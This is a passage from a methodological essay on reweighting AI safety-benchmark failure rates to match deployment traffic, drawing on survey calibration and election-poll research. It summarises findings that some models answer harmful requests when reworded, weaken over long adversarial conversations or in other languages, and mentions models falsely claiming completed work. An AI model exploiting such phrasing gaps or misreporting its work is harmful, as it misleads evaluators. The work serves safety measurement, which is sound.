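$$\sum_U \theta_k M_k e_k .$$

The residual $e_k$ is the part of the outcome that the calibration variables do not explain. $M_k$ is the best linear prediction of $1/\theta_k$, the inverse of the selection chance, from the calibration variables. The product $\theta_k M_k$ is the average number of times the weighted sample counts member $k$ of the population, and it should be 1. In the topic-only calibration, it is 7.5 for sensitive adversarial prompts and 50 for ordinary adversarial ones.

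The nearbias is zero in two cases. If the outcome is an exact linear function of the calibration variables, every $e_k$ is zero and miscounting causes no bias. If the inverse selection chance is an exact linear function of them, every $\theta_k M_k$ is 1 and the residuals sum to zero. Because the expression multiplies the two kinds of error, variables that predict both the outcome and the inverse selection chance fairly well can leave little bias, even if they predict neither exactly.

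Särndal and Lundström doubt that either condition is ever met in practice. A large survey asks dozens of questions, and they call it "a vain hope" that the same variables would explain every answer perfectly. For matched groups, the condition on selection requires everyone in a group to have the same chance of responding. They write that few would believe this of groups defined by age and sex, although statisticians often assume it because it is convenient. Särndal and Lundström conclude that some bias always remains and that the practical task is to reduce it.

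A safety tester may care about only one kind of failure, and the variables need to explain only each prompt's chance of failure, because the randomness in any single response is unrelated to how the prompt got into the benchmark. Even so, the first route requires a complete account of what makes the model misbehave, and a tester who had one would have little need for a benchmark.

The second route is open to a developer who draws prompts from traffic, though it looks hopeless for prompts that people wrote or searched for. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the oversampling. Developers would know each conversation's chance of being selected, because they would have set it.

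The two routes also explain the results for separate totals. Matching topic and wording separately would satisfy the first condition if their effects on the failure rate added up, but they don't. It would satisfy the second if the inverse selection chances added up, but the ratios of traffic share to benchmark share are far from additive: 0.008 for sensitive adversarial prompts, 0.225 for sensitive plain ones, 0.095 for ordinary adversarial ones and 9.4 for ordinary plain ones. Raking does much better because it requires these ratios to multiply rather than add, which is closer to true here.

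### A constructed population and an indicator for choosing variables

Särndal and Lundström constructed a population of 6,000 to see how bias falls as calibration improves. It had an outcome and two auxiliary variables, whose correlations with the outcome were 0.76 and 0.73. They divided each variable into eight, four or two groups, or left it out, which gave 16 possible calibrations. They tried four response patterns, each with an average response rate of 70%.

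In one pattern, the chance of responding rose with both auxiliary variables, and the uncorrected total was 13.2% too high. Matching eight groups of the first variable alone reduced the error to 3.4%, and matching eight groups of each reduced it to 0.2%. In another pattern, the chance of responding fell as both variables rose, and the uncorrected total was 17.7% too low. The total was still 7.6% too low after matching the first variable and 2.8% too low after matching both. Leaving out one of the two variables that drove selection therefore left about 26% of the original bias in the first pattern and 43% in the second. More bias would have remained if the two variables had not been correlated.

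The response patterns closest to safety testing are the two in which the chance of responding depended directly on the outcome. With the fullest calibration, the error shrank from 13.1% to 3.6% in one and from −20.5% to −8.2% in the other. OpenAI's test sets of cases that earlier models handled badly resemble these patterns. Selection in the survey setting is also much less uneven than in a typical benchmark. In the worked example, a sensitive adversarial prompt in traffic is about 1,100 times as likely to be represented in the benchmark as an ordinary plain one.

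Särndal and Lundström's population contained an interaction between the two auxiliary variables. Matching on combinations of the two variables left less bias than matching on each variable separately, as it did in the worked example.

Särndal and Lundström mainly propose an indicator, written $q^2$, for choosing among possible calibration variables. The indicator is the variance of the predicted inverse response chances among respondents, so it is high when the variables capture large differences in who responds. They show that the remaining share of the bias should fall roughly linearly as the indicator rises. In the constructed population, the population version of the indicator ranked the 16 calibrations in nearly the same order as their remaining bias, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99.

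Särndal and Lundström also applied it to a Swedish crime survey of 10,000 people, of whom 77.8% responded. At each step they added the variable that raised the indicator most. Country of birth came first, followed by income, age and gender, and the gains tapered off after about six variables. Some estimates moved by two percentage points or more as variables were added, but they note that the final estimates were not guaranteed to be closer to the truth.

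The indicator doesn't use the outcome. That helps a statistical office, which wants one set of weights for every question, but it can mislead a safety tester. For a benchmark, the indicator is the variance of the calibration weights when their average is 1. In the worked example it is 3.5 for topic and 2.2 for wording, so a tester relying on it would match topic. Yet matching wording alone gives 1.60%, which is closer to the truth than the 2.72% from topic alone, because wording is more closely related to whether the model fails, even though the benchmark differs from traffic more in topic. A higher indicator also means a smaller effective sample size, which by Kish's formula is the number of prompts divided by one plus this variance.

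### What varies within a topic label

Testers are most likely to calibrate on topic alone, since harm categories are the labels that benchmarks usually have. Yu and colleagues did this when they computed a "calibrated frequency" for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, in four harm categories of the AIR 2024 benchmark. They took the category shares from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. For self-harm, multiplying a 2.2% non-refusal rate by a 0.05% share of conversations gives about one failure per 100,000 queries.

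Two of the four published estimates don't equal the product of their factors. They are given as 1.15% for violence and extremism and 0.12% for sexual content, but multiplying the factors gives 0.15% and 0.90%, which reverses their order. The method also assumes that a sexual-content prompt in AIR 2024 is as likely to cause a failure as one from a WildChat user. Language models wrote most of the AIR 2024 prompts, with human review, and each is a single message. Yu and colleagues intend the figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates, but an unmatched feature like the one in the worked example would produce an error of nearly a factor of ten.

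Wording is an obvious example of a feature that may be left unmatched. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical information about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. The model fully answered the one phrased as an engineering problem and refused the one that opened by asking how to light the charge. This is a single pair, chosen to illustrate a point, but the request that sounded worse got the safer response. A benchmark full of openly malicious requests could therefore make such a model look safer than it is on that topic.

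Intent is a closely related feature. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. The harm category, the type of help requested and the level of detail stay the same within a set. Across 20 models, the share of sets in which all three responses were safe was consistently lower than the average share of safe responses. This is partly guaranteed by arithmetic, since one unsafe response makes the whole set count as unsafe. The more informative results are that models with similar averages differed a good deal in their share of fully safe sets, and that paraphrasing the ambiguous requests often changed whether the responses were safe.

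They also found that models were safe across whole sets most often when the user wanted a plan or procedure, and much less often when the user wanted an explanation or help with troubleshooting. So a tester who matched harm category and intent, but not the type of help requested, would have missed these differences. The mix of intents in a benchmark like this is also a design choice. Each set has exactly one malicious prompt and one benign one, and nobody would expect users to send them in equal numbers.

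Some of these features are hard to match because nobody has labelled them. In *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of Kazakh safety prompts, 76.7% of the health prompts contain a question mark but only 14.2% of the family prompts do. A tester could count question marks automatically. But the prompts also differ in whether the harmful intent is stated or implied by the situation, and the released data have no label for that. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to label intent in about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. They warn that intent is partly subjective and that their classifier tended to call ambiguous prompts malicious. To use such labels for calibration, a tester would have to run the same classifier on both the benchmark and the traffic.

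Failure rates can also change a great deal during a conversation. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 conversations, all on one topic, in which the user says they intend to self-treat a medical problem. Models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first responses, 63.0% of second responses and 53.1% of third responses. The ranking of models changed too. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first responses than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), but 96.2% of its conversations that began safely later turned unsafe, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

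Length is probably not the whole cause. Among conversations in *TAF-MED* that began safely, 79.9% turned unsafe at the second response when the user brought up what other people do, compared with only 21.5% when the user asked about getting the drug from a pharmacy. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed conversations to 101 messages and found that the models' responses became less safe as the simulated user persisted, but it also does not attribute this to length alone. The simulated user's messages generally looked safer as the conversation went on, so a tester who sorted prompts by the latest message could put some of the most dangerous moments in the ordinary group.

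*Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) contains an interaction of the kind that separate totals miss. It tested how accurately models answered yes-or-no questions as conversations grew longer. Qwen2.5 became less accurate with length, and also less willing to admit that it didn't know, but only when the conversation contained misleading material. Phi-4 responded to misleading material by admitting ignorance more often. Matching the average length of conversations and the share with misleading content would not correct Qwen2.5's score unless the two also occurred together as often as in traffic. (A benchmark with only single messages has no later turns to reweight at all.)

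The evidence on language comes from tests that translate the same requests into other languages. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave no unsafe responses to 75 harmful requests in English and 35 unsafe responses (9.3%) to 375 translated versions across five other languages. With only 75 English requests, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%, and both the translation and the grading were automated. Still, the gap is hard to explain by chance.

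The language effect varies in size with the topic and can also change direction. The same model would reproduce English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so on copyright requests the violation occurred in English. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), human annotators found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by an amount that varied with the type of harm. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) finds gaps on individual prompts that remain after allowing for each language's general effect. These gaps were stable when the researchers repeated the test, and grader disagreement accounted for little of them. A tester who rakes on topic and language would miss gaps like these.

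### Differences between benchmark prompts and traffic

All of this evidence concerns one factor in the product, the effect of a feature on failures. Bias also requires the feature's distribution to differ between the benchmark and traffic, which has been measured less directly.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two popular collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from a public chat data set. Benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 for text similarity to each other and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. Much of that difference must be due to topic, since few ordinary users ask about weapons, and calibrating on topic would remove that part. Kaur also points out that the real queries represent ordinary use, so the comparison is little help in judging how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Any inference from one set of prompts to the other needs an assumption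 that links them, such as premise 1.

Traffic also varies within a single dataset. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, split the English prompts in WildChat by date, type of user and place. They compared the parts using MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 when two sets of texts are similar. Randomly drawn pairs of samples averaged about 0.96. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, those from different groups of users 0.61, and those from different places only 0.05.

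Seegmiller and Preum then read 30 pairs of prompts for each kind of split. They found that later prompts tended to be longer and more structured, with explicit instructions about format, and suggest that this reflects changing expectations as well as changing topics. A topic label would miss this kind of shift in wording. Their study measured the quality of responses, not their safety, so it doesn't show how much such a shift would change a failure rate.

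Williams and colleagues measured how failure rates changed when they reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the failure rates on the two sets differed by a factor of at most about 2.5. They had matched no features, but both sets were uniform samples of real traffic, collected months apart, and neither was selected for difficulty.

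## When matching some features makes the error larger

Matching only some of the relevant features can move a tester's estimate further from the deployment rate, even though matching topic alone removed most of the error in absolute terms in the worked example. Many survey researchers have thought that partial matching would at least reduce the error. Särndal (1986), in *A regression approach to estimation in the presence of nonresponse*, concluded that estimators using strong covariates (variables closely related to the outcome) are considerably more resistant to nonresponse bias. According to Wildner, Bosch and Meinfelder (2026), in *Calibrating Nonresponse Bias*, the prevailing assumption was that removing the bias in a matched variable would always remove some of the bias in any outcome that depends on it. A small invented example is enough to disprove this assumption.

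### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a model fails on 0.2% of short, plainly worded prompts. Long conversations and adversarial wording each add one percentage point to the failure rate, and together they add two. In traffic, 40% of prompts come from long conversations and 5% have adversarial wording. In the benchmark, those shares are 5% and 40%. The two features are independent in both sets.

| What the tester matches | Weighted share that is long | Weighted share that is adversarial | Score |
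|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 40% | 0.65% |
| Length only | 40% | 40% | 1.00% |
| Wording only | 5% | 5% | 0.30% |
| Length and wording | 40% | 5% | 0.65% |

The raw score equals the deployment failure rate of 0.65%, but only because two errors happen to cancel. The benchmark has too few long conversations, which lowers the score by 0.35 percentage points, and too many adversarial prompts, which raises it by the same amount. In a million queries the model would fail about 6,500 times. Matching only length removes the first error and leaves the second, so the forecast would be 10,000 failures. Matching only wording does the reverse, and the forecast would be 3,000.

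Matching one feature can make the error larger even when the cancellation is imperfect. If 60% of the benchmark had adversarial wording, the raw score would be 0.85%, which is already too high, and matching length would raise it to 1.20%.

Thomsen (1973), in *A Note on the Efficiency of Weighting Subclass Means*, worked out when weighting by groups does harm. Write $B$ for the part of the raw bias that comes from having the groups in the wrong proportions, and $A$ for the part that comes from differences within groups. The raw score has a bias of $B + A$. Weighting removes $B$, so the remaining bias is $A$. If $A$ and $B$ have the same sign, weighting never increases the bias. If they have opposite signs, weighting reduces the bias only when

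$$2|A| < |B| .$$

For the length groups in the table, $B$ is −0.35 points and $A$ is +0.35 points, so the condition fails by a wide margin. Matching length would have helped only if fewer than 22.5% of the benchmark prompts had adversarial wording.

Thomsen applied the rule to Norway's 1967 survey of household spending. People living alone responded less often than larger households and spent much less on food, which by itself made the average food bill about 215 kroner too high. Weighting by household size removes this error, so it improves the estimate unless nonresponse within the size groups makes the average more than about 108 kroner too low. Thomsen could estimate the 215 kroner from the survey, but could not estimate the error within groups from the respondents' answers.

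A safety tester is in the same position. She can calculate $B$, which is the raw score minus the calibrated score, but not $A$. Thomsen's condition then depends on which of the two scores is closer to the deployment rate. In the earlier worked example, topic calibration moved the score from 12.81% to 2.72%, so it would have made the error larger only if the true rate had been above the midpoint, 7.8%. (If error is measured as a ratio, the dividing line is the geometric mean of the two scores, 5.9%.) A tester may well know enough about her traffic to rule out a rate that high, but she would find it much harder to choose between 0.65% and 1.00%.

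### A linear model of selection

Wildner and colleagues give an example in which weighting a survey by age makes its estimate worse. Suppose that people with headaches tend to skip the survey, and that older people have more headaches. Suppose also that headaches are unrelated to income in the population as a whole, so the average income of the respondents is correct. The sample still has too few older people, and a statistician who notices this will probably weight by age. If income rises with age, the weighting favors people with higher incomes, and the estimated average becomes too high.

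If older people have more headaches and higher incomes, but headaches and income are unrelated overall, then among people of the same age, those with headaches must tend to earn less. The respondents in each age group are therefore richer than the group as a whole. This error offset the effect of having too few older people until the weighting corrected the shortage.

In a variant of the example, people with headaches also earn less overall. The raw average is then already too high, and weighting by age raises it further.

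Their general model has three variables. $Z$ drives selection and nobody observes it, $X$ is the calibration variable, and $Y$ is the outcome. The relationships between them are linear, and a unit's chance of entering the sample depends only on $Z$. After weighting to match the population average of $X$, the bias in the average of $Y$ is

$$b_{Y^w} = b_{Z'}\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_Z}\left(\rho_{YZ} - \frac{\rho_{XY}\,\rho_{XZ} - \rho_{YZ}\,\rho_{XZ}^2\,\delta}{1 - \rho_{XZ}^2\,\delta}\right).$$

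Here $b_{Z'}$ is the sample's average of $Z$ minus the population's, $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_Z$ are population standard deviations, and each $\rho$ is the population correlation between the two variables in its subscript. The symbol $\delta$ is the share of the variance of $Z$ that selection removes, so it is zero if $Z$ varies as much in the sample as in the population.

The formula becomes easier to read if we put the bracket over a common denominator:

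$$b_{Y^w} = b_{Z'}\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_Z}\cdot\frac{\rho_{YZ} - \rho_{XY}\,\rho_{XZ}}{1 - \rho_{XZ}^2\,\delta} .$$

Without weighting, the bias is $b_{Z'}(\sigma_Y/\sigma_Z)\,\rho_{YZ}$, so the raw average is unbiased when $Y$ and $Z$ are uncorrelated. The weighted average is unbiased when $\rho_{YZ} = \rho_{XY}\,\rho_{XZ}$, which means that $X$ accounts for all of the correlation between selection and outcome. This is the linear counterpart of premise 1.

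Weighting goes from helpful to harmful where the two biases are equal in size and opposite in sign. If $\rho_{XY}$ and $\rho_{XZ}$ have the same sign, weighting increases the bias when

$$\rho_{YZ} < \frac{\rho_{XY}\,\rho_{XZ}}{2 - \rho_{XZ}^2\,\delta},$$

and if they have opposite signs, it increases the bias when $\rho_{YZ}$ is greater than that fraction. Wildner and colleagues state this as an exact rule, but their own formula allows one further case. If $\delta$ is large and $X$ is only weakly related to $Y$, selection can reverse the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ within the sample, and weighting then moves the estimate in the wrong direction. With a negligible $\delta$ the rule is exact, and the threshold is simply half the product of the two correlations.

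Take $\rho_{XY} = \rho_{XZ} = 0.5$ and a negligible $\delta$, and suppose that the sample's average of $Z$ is one standard deviation too high. The biases, in standard deviations of $Y$, are then:

| Correlation of $Y$ and $Z$ | Bias before matching $X$ | Bias after matching $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

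If $Y$ and $Z$ are uncorrelated, matching $X$ turns a correct estimate into one that is a quarter of a standard deviation too low. In the cancellation example, the chance of failure in the traffic has a standard deviation of 0.54 percentage points, so an error of a quarter of that would be 0.13 points, on a deployment rate of 0.65%.

For a benchmark, $Y$ is whether the model fails, $X$ might be the length of the conversation, and $Z$ is whatever led the tester to include a prompt, such as how dangerous it looks on its own. Long conversations may look less dangerous because the latest message often seems harmless, so $\rho_{XZ}$ is negative. They may also cause more failures, as later turns did for medical advice in *TAF-MED*, so $\rho_{XY}$ is positive. Matching length will then raise the score. If prompts that look dangerous also cause more failures than average, the raw score was already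 too high, so matching length makes the error larger, as in the second headache example.

Most safety benchmarks overrepresent sensitive topics, which raise the failure rate, so matching topic to deployment traffic lowers the measured rate. This moves the estimate in the right direction if the raw rate is too high, but it can overcorrect and make the estimate too low.

### Earlier warnings

Wildner and colleagues credit Oh and Scheuren (1983) and Bethlehem (1988) with noticing that weighting can occasionally increase bias. Thomsen's rule is older than both papers. Nguyen and Zhang point out in *An appraisal of common reweighting methods for nonresponse in household surveys* that Oh and Scheuren studied weighting in the same grouped setting.

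*Multiple Auxiliary Variables in Nonresponse Adjustment* (Kreuter and Olson, 2011) provides the closest survey counterpart to the cancellation example. In a survey about income, older people tend to earn more but are less willing to take part, while more educated people tend to earn more and are more willing. These two biases can cancel, leaving the raw average correct. Weighting by education alone would then make the average too low, and weighting by age alone would make it too high.

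Kreuter and Olson simulated 54 populations of a million people in which two variables affected the outcome to varying degrees. They also varied how strongly those variables affected whether people responded. When the variables affected the outcome in opposite directions, the raw average was sometimes unbiased even though both variables strongly predicted response and outcome. Adjusting for only one variable substantially increased the bias whenever that variable had a moderate or strong effect on both response and outcome. Adjusting for both variables always gave the least biased estimate. But when their effects cancelled exactly, even this full adjustment increased the typical error, because there was no bias to remove and the unequal weights added noise.

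Kreuter and Olson had a real case in mind, the Wisconsin Divorce Study, where age and number of children each predicted both who took part and how long the marriage had lasted. Adjusting for the two together left the average length of marriage unchanged, and they think opposing effects are the likely reason. So cancellation seems to occur outside simulations, but we can't tell from this case how often.

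### Bias amplification

Lesage, Haziza and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *A cautionary tale on instrumental calibration*, found much larger errors in a variant of the method called instrumental calibration. Ordinary calibration computes the weights from the variables whose totals it matches, while instrumental calibration lets the weights depend on one variable and matches the total of another. Statisticians use it when they suspect that selection depends on a variable with no known total, possibly the outcome itself. A tester might try it if she believed that adversarial wording drove selection but did not know how common such wording was in traffic. She would let the weights vary with wording and set them so that the topic totals matched those in traffic.

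This works only if topic is unrelated to selection among prompts with the same wording. Lesage and colleagues show how this condition can fail, using the example of a survey of household income in a large city. The statistician suspects that income affects response, and matches the known total of floor area. But people with long commutes are harder to reach, and they tend to live in larger homes. Floor area is therefore related to response even among households with the same income, which biases the estimate.

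In the linear case, the bias is proportional to

$$\beta_1\,\frac{\Gamma_2}{\Gamma_1},$$

where $\beta_1$ is the effect of the variable that drives the weights on the outcome, $\Gamma_1$ is the strength of its link to the matched variable, and $\Gamma_2$ is the strength of the matched variable's link to the hidden cause of selection. Because $\Gamma_1$ is in the denominator, a weak link between income and floor area multiplies the error. Lesage and colleagues call this bias amplification, a term that Judea Pearl coined in work on causal inference.

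In the simulation, the unadjusted total was 9.0% too low. Instrumental calibration reduced the error to 1.6% when $\Gamma_1$ was 0.6 and $\Gamma_2$ was 0.1, but increased it to 23.5% when $\Gamma_1$ was 0.2 and $\Gamma_2$ was 0.5. In that worst case, ordinary calibration gave a total 9.6% too low.

Lesage and colleagues conclude that ordinary calibration carries no risk of amplification and may be the more prudent choice when nobody can find a suitable matched variable. Their results still show it doing slight harm, since 9.6% is worse than 9.0%. The cause appears to be the one Wildner and colleagues describe, in which a hidden influence on response made high values of the matched variable too common in the sample, so the correction lowered an estimate that was already too low. These findings are compatible because ordinary calibration can increase an error but does not divide by a weak correlation,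 so the error is much less likely to become very large. A tester without a traffic total for wording would do better to leave wording unmatched than to recover it through topic, especially as testers usually select on topic directly.

### From a linear model to rare failures

Model failures are rare yes-or-no events, and many prompt features are yes-or-no too. But Wildner and colleagues assume that all three variables are numeric and linearly related. They argue that a linear model gives clear results and tolerates moderate departures from linearity, and that strange outcomes in a linear model will probably be more extreme in a non-linear one. For yes-or-no variables, they suggest recoding the two values as points on a normal scale and still assuming linearity.

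Because most responses are safe whatever the prompt, any feature has a low correlation with the verdict on a single response. In the cancellation example, the correlation with length is only 0.06. This does not change whether $\rho_{YZ}$ is above or below the threshold, because the randomness in individual verdicts reduces $\rho_{XY}$ and $\rho_{YZ}$ by the same factor.

The treatment of $\delta$ is a bigger problem. Selection into a survey usually makes the sample less varied in $Z$, and Wildner and colleagues suggest neglecting the term that contains $\delta$ as a first approximation. A benchmark that collects rare kinds of prompts makes the sample more varied. In the worked example, adversarial prompts were 1.45% of traffic and 70% of the benchmark. The variance of a yes-or-no feature is its share multiplied by one minus its share, so it rises from 0.014 in traffic to 0.21 in the benchmark.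 If $Z$ were adversarial wording, $\delta$ would be about −14. With a correlation of 0.5 between $X$ and $Z$, the denominator of the simplified formula would then be about 4.4, while the approximation assumes it is 1.

The linear model also can't capture interactions between features, because it gives each feature a constant effect. In the worked example, the effect of adversarial wording depended on the topic, which a single correlation can't represent.

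Adjustment could still increase the error in variations of both simulations, but neither simulation included an outcome as rare as a safety failure. Kreuter and Olson split each matched variable in half at its median and found the same pattern of harm from adjusting for one variable alone. Lesage and colleagues used an outcome that rose exponentially. The largest error from instrumental calibration grew to 55.6% and the unadjusted error to 21.2%, so calibration multiplied the error by about 2.6, as in their original simulation.

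Thomsen's rule does not depend on any of these assumptions. It compares averages within and between groups, so it holds for rare failures, uneven selection and any kind of interaction. For safety scores, the formula of Wildner and colleagues is better for estimating the likely direction of an error than its size.

### Which features to match

Wildner and colleagues "remain proponents of sample calibration" and advise choosing the variables with some knowledge of how selection works. They recommend particular caution when selection is probably almost unrelated to the outcome but weighting would move the estimate a lot, and also when the product of the three correlations is negative, as with conversation length above.

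To apply this advice, a tester needs at least rough values for the correlations. The sample gives an estimate of $\rho_{XY}$. Wildner and colleagues show how to estimate $\rho_{XZ}$ from a survey's response rate and the shift in the mean and variance of $X$, assuming normal distributions. A benchmark of written or collected prompts has no response rate, but its tester can at least see which features are too common. The tester has to judge $\rho_{YZ}$ because it can't be estimated from the data. A tester who deliberately looked for prompts that cause failures knows that this correlation is probably positive, whereas pollsters can only guess why people hang up.

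Nguyen and Zhang make a simpler recommendation, based on Norway's labour force and living conditions surveys, to match the variables more closely associated with the outcome. They found this always useful, whereas matching the variables most strongly associated with nonresponse did not necessarily help. Their recommendation is sensible as a general preference, but following it can still increase the error if the biases from different features had been cancelling each other. In the example, length accounts for about five sixths of the variation in failure chances across traffic, and matching it alone still increased the error.

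It doesn't follow that the tester should have kept the raw score. Suppose that the developer releases a new model for which a long conversation adds only 0.2 points to the failure rate instead of 1, with everything else unchanged. The deployment rate falls by almost half, but the raw score barely moves:

| | Old model | New model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment rate | 0.65% | 0.33% | 0.32 points |
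| Raw score | 0.65% | 0.61% | 0.04 points |
| Score with length matched | 1.00% | 0.68% | 0.32 points |

The raw score was right for the old model only because its two errors happened to cancel, and it is nearly twice the true rate for the new one. The length-matched score is too high for both models, but the difference between the two scores is exactly the true improvement, because the excess of adversarial prompts adds the same 0.35 points to both. That difference would be wrong if the new model also handled adversarial wording differently. A tester who wants the true rate as well as the improvement needs to match both features. If she can match only length, she should expect the score to be too high.

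Matching only some features is most likely to increase the error when the raw score is already close to the deployment rate. A benchmark full of jailbreaks may overstate the rate by a factor of forty, and matching its topics is then very unlikely to increase the error. The risk is higher with a set of recent real conversations. The two sets of traffic that Williams and colleagues compared already gave failure rates within a factor of about 2.5 of each other, so correcting for a single feature could easily make the estimate less accurate.

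## How much bias weighting removed in surveys with known answers

Survey researchers can sometimes check a weighted estimate against the true figure from an election result, a vaccination register or a much better survey. In the broadest check of this kind, the best weighting removed about 30% of the bias. Särndal and Lundström removed far more in parts of their constructed population, but they had both variables that response depended on.

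### Online samples checked against federal surveys

Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, ran this check for the Pew Research Center. In June and July 2016 they surveyed more than 10,000 people through each of three companies that recruit volunteers online. Like the prompts in a benchmark, these volunteers were not drawn with known probabilities. The questionnaire included 24 questions that high-quality federal surveys had also asked, on topics such as voting, smoking, home ownership and tablet use. The federal figures are also estimates, so the measured biases are approximate.

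The researchers drew random subsamples of 2,000 to 8,000 people and weighted each one with two sets of variables. The basic set was age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, and region. The larger set added party identification, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian. They tried raking, matching, propensity weighting and four combinations of these. Matching keeps only the 1,500 respondents who most resemble a representative target sample, and propensity weighting models each person's chance of being in the sample.

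| Weighting | Average bias over 24 questions |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 points |
| Raking on demographics and political variables | 6.3 points |
| Best method, with demographics and political variables | 6.0 points |

Adding four political variables to the raking reduced the bias by 1.4 points. No elaborate method beat raking by more than 0.3 points, and matching on its own was a full point worse than raking in samples of 2,000. Raking left an average bias of 6.3 points with both 2,000 and 8,000 people, although the margin of error shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5. Mercer and colleagues attributed the remaining bias to other, not yet identified characteristics on which the volunteers differed from the public.

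The reduction in bias also varied widely between questions. Questions on political engagement had an average bias of 22.3 points before weighting. Combining all three methods reduced it to 19.4 points with demographics alone and to 10.6 with the political variables added. Weighting on voter registration probably explains much of the larger reduction, because the share of registered voters in the raw samples was 19 points too high. Even after this weighting, the share who said they had voted in 2014 was 17 points too high, though some may have said so without having voted. Weighting made little difference to the bias on questions about family and personal characteristics.

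For questions about personal finances, weighting increased the bias. The volunteers were poorer than the general public, and the share living in a household that had received food stamps was 13 percentage points too high. They were also better educated, which normally goes with higher incomes. Matching education gave more weight to people with less schooling, who tended to be poorer still, so the weighted sample looked even poorer. Adding the political variables increased the bias again, because the samples had too many registered voters, who tend to be better off. As in the cancellation example, weighting removed an error that had been offsetting another. Mercer and colleagues suggest adding a direct measure of people's economic situation.

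The same weights therefore improved the estimates of voting and worsened those of income. A tester who uses one set of weights for every kind of misbehaviour should expect similarly mixed results. Weighting by topic and language might correct the estimated rate of dangerous instructions quite well but not improve the estimated rate of false claims about completed work.

Weights fitted to the whole population may also remove less bias from estimates for subgroups. After raking on all the variables, estimates for Hispanic respondents still had an average bias of 10.5 points. Similarly, weights fitted to all traffic may leave bias in the failure rates for individual languages.

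### Election polls in 2016 and 2020

Before the 2016 US presidential election, polls in several Midwestern states overstated support for Hillary Clinton against Donald Trump. Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, investigated for the American Association for Public Opinion Research. College graduates are more likely than other people to answer surveys, and in 2016 they were also more likely to vote for Clinton. Yet only 18% of pollsters' final polls in Michigan, 27% in Wisconsin and 52% nationally weighted on education. (These figures count pollsters who didn't disclose their variables as not having used education, which the committee thought was nearly always right.)

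Two university pollsters later redid their weights. The University of New Hampshire's poll, weighted to match age, gender and region, showed Clinton ahead by 11 points in a state she won by 0.4. Adding education to the weights produced a tie. Michigan State University's poll showed her ahead by 17 points in a state she lost by 0.2, and adding education reduced the lead to 10. Most of the Michigan interviews took place before mid-October, so part of the remaining error is probably due to voters changing their minds afterward.

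Leaving education out of the weighting had done little harm in earlier elections. In 2012 the most and the least educated voters both favoured Barack Obama, so the surplus of postgraduates in the samples made up for the shortage of people who left school early. The director of the New Hampshire poll said that education had never made any difference there and that he preferred to use as few weights as possible. In 2016 the relationship between education and voting changed, while the imbalance in the samples stayed much the same. A tester could be misled in the same way, because a feature that had no effect on the old model's failures may matter for the new one, even if neither the benchmark nor the traffic has changed.

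The evidence on weighting on education is less clear for online polls. Among five online pollsters with results in the same seven contests, the three that weighted on education were no more accurate than the two that didn't, though the five also differed in other ways. Dividing education into five categories instead of three changed the estimates in four national polls by less than 0.4 points on average and did not consistently improve them.

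For some polls in four closely fought states, Kennedy and colleagues also had the individual responses, and could compare the raw error with the error after all adjustments. The adjustments included weighting and, in most cases, a model of who was likely to vote. Each entry in the table shows by how many points the poll overstated Clinton's lead, before and after:

| Pollster | Wisconsin | Pennsylvania | North Carolina | Florida |
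|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyMonkey | 10 → 3 | 8 → 4 | 15 → 11 | 5 → 3 |
| Marquette | 11 → 7 | – | – | – |
| Monmouth | 6 → 8 | 5 → 5 | 4 → 5 | – |
| CNN/ORC | – | 2 → 5 | 8 → 5 | 0 → 3 |

Weighting improved six of the eleven polls and made four worse. On these rounded figures, the average error fell by about a fifth, from 6.7 points to 5.4. In Wisconsin, SurveyMonkey's weights mainly corrected an imbalance in education. CNN/ORC's raw Florida figures were almost exactly right, but the adjustments made them less accurate by raising the black share of the sample from 10% to 14%. Black respondents favoured Clinton by 92 points, and fewer black voters turned out than in 2012. Pollsters have to guess who will vote, so their weighting targets can be wrong in a way that census totals usually are not.

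By 2020 most pollsters were weighting on education. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Josh Clinton and colleagues, 2022) found that 92% of the 317 late state polls that disclosed their weighting had done so. National polls still had their largest average error in 40 years. They overstated Joe Biden's lead over Trump by an average of 3.9 points, and state polls overstated it by 4.3.

To find the cause, Clinton and colleagues reweighted several polls to reproduce the actual result. The demographic shares hardly changed, but the share of Republicans had to rise. Matching reasonable targets for party or 2016 vote did not fully correct the error. One possible reason is that Republicans who answered polls were more willing to vote for Democrats than Republicans who didn't. Premise 1 would then have been false within each party, and matching the correct share of Republicans would not have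 helped. The task force couldn't test this explanation because nobody knew how the people who refused to take part had voted.

### Vaccine surveys with up to 250,000 respondents a week

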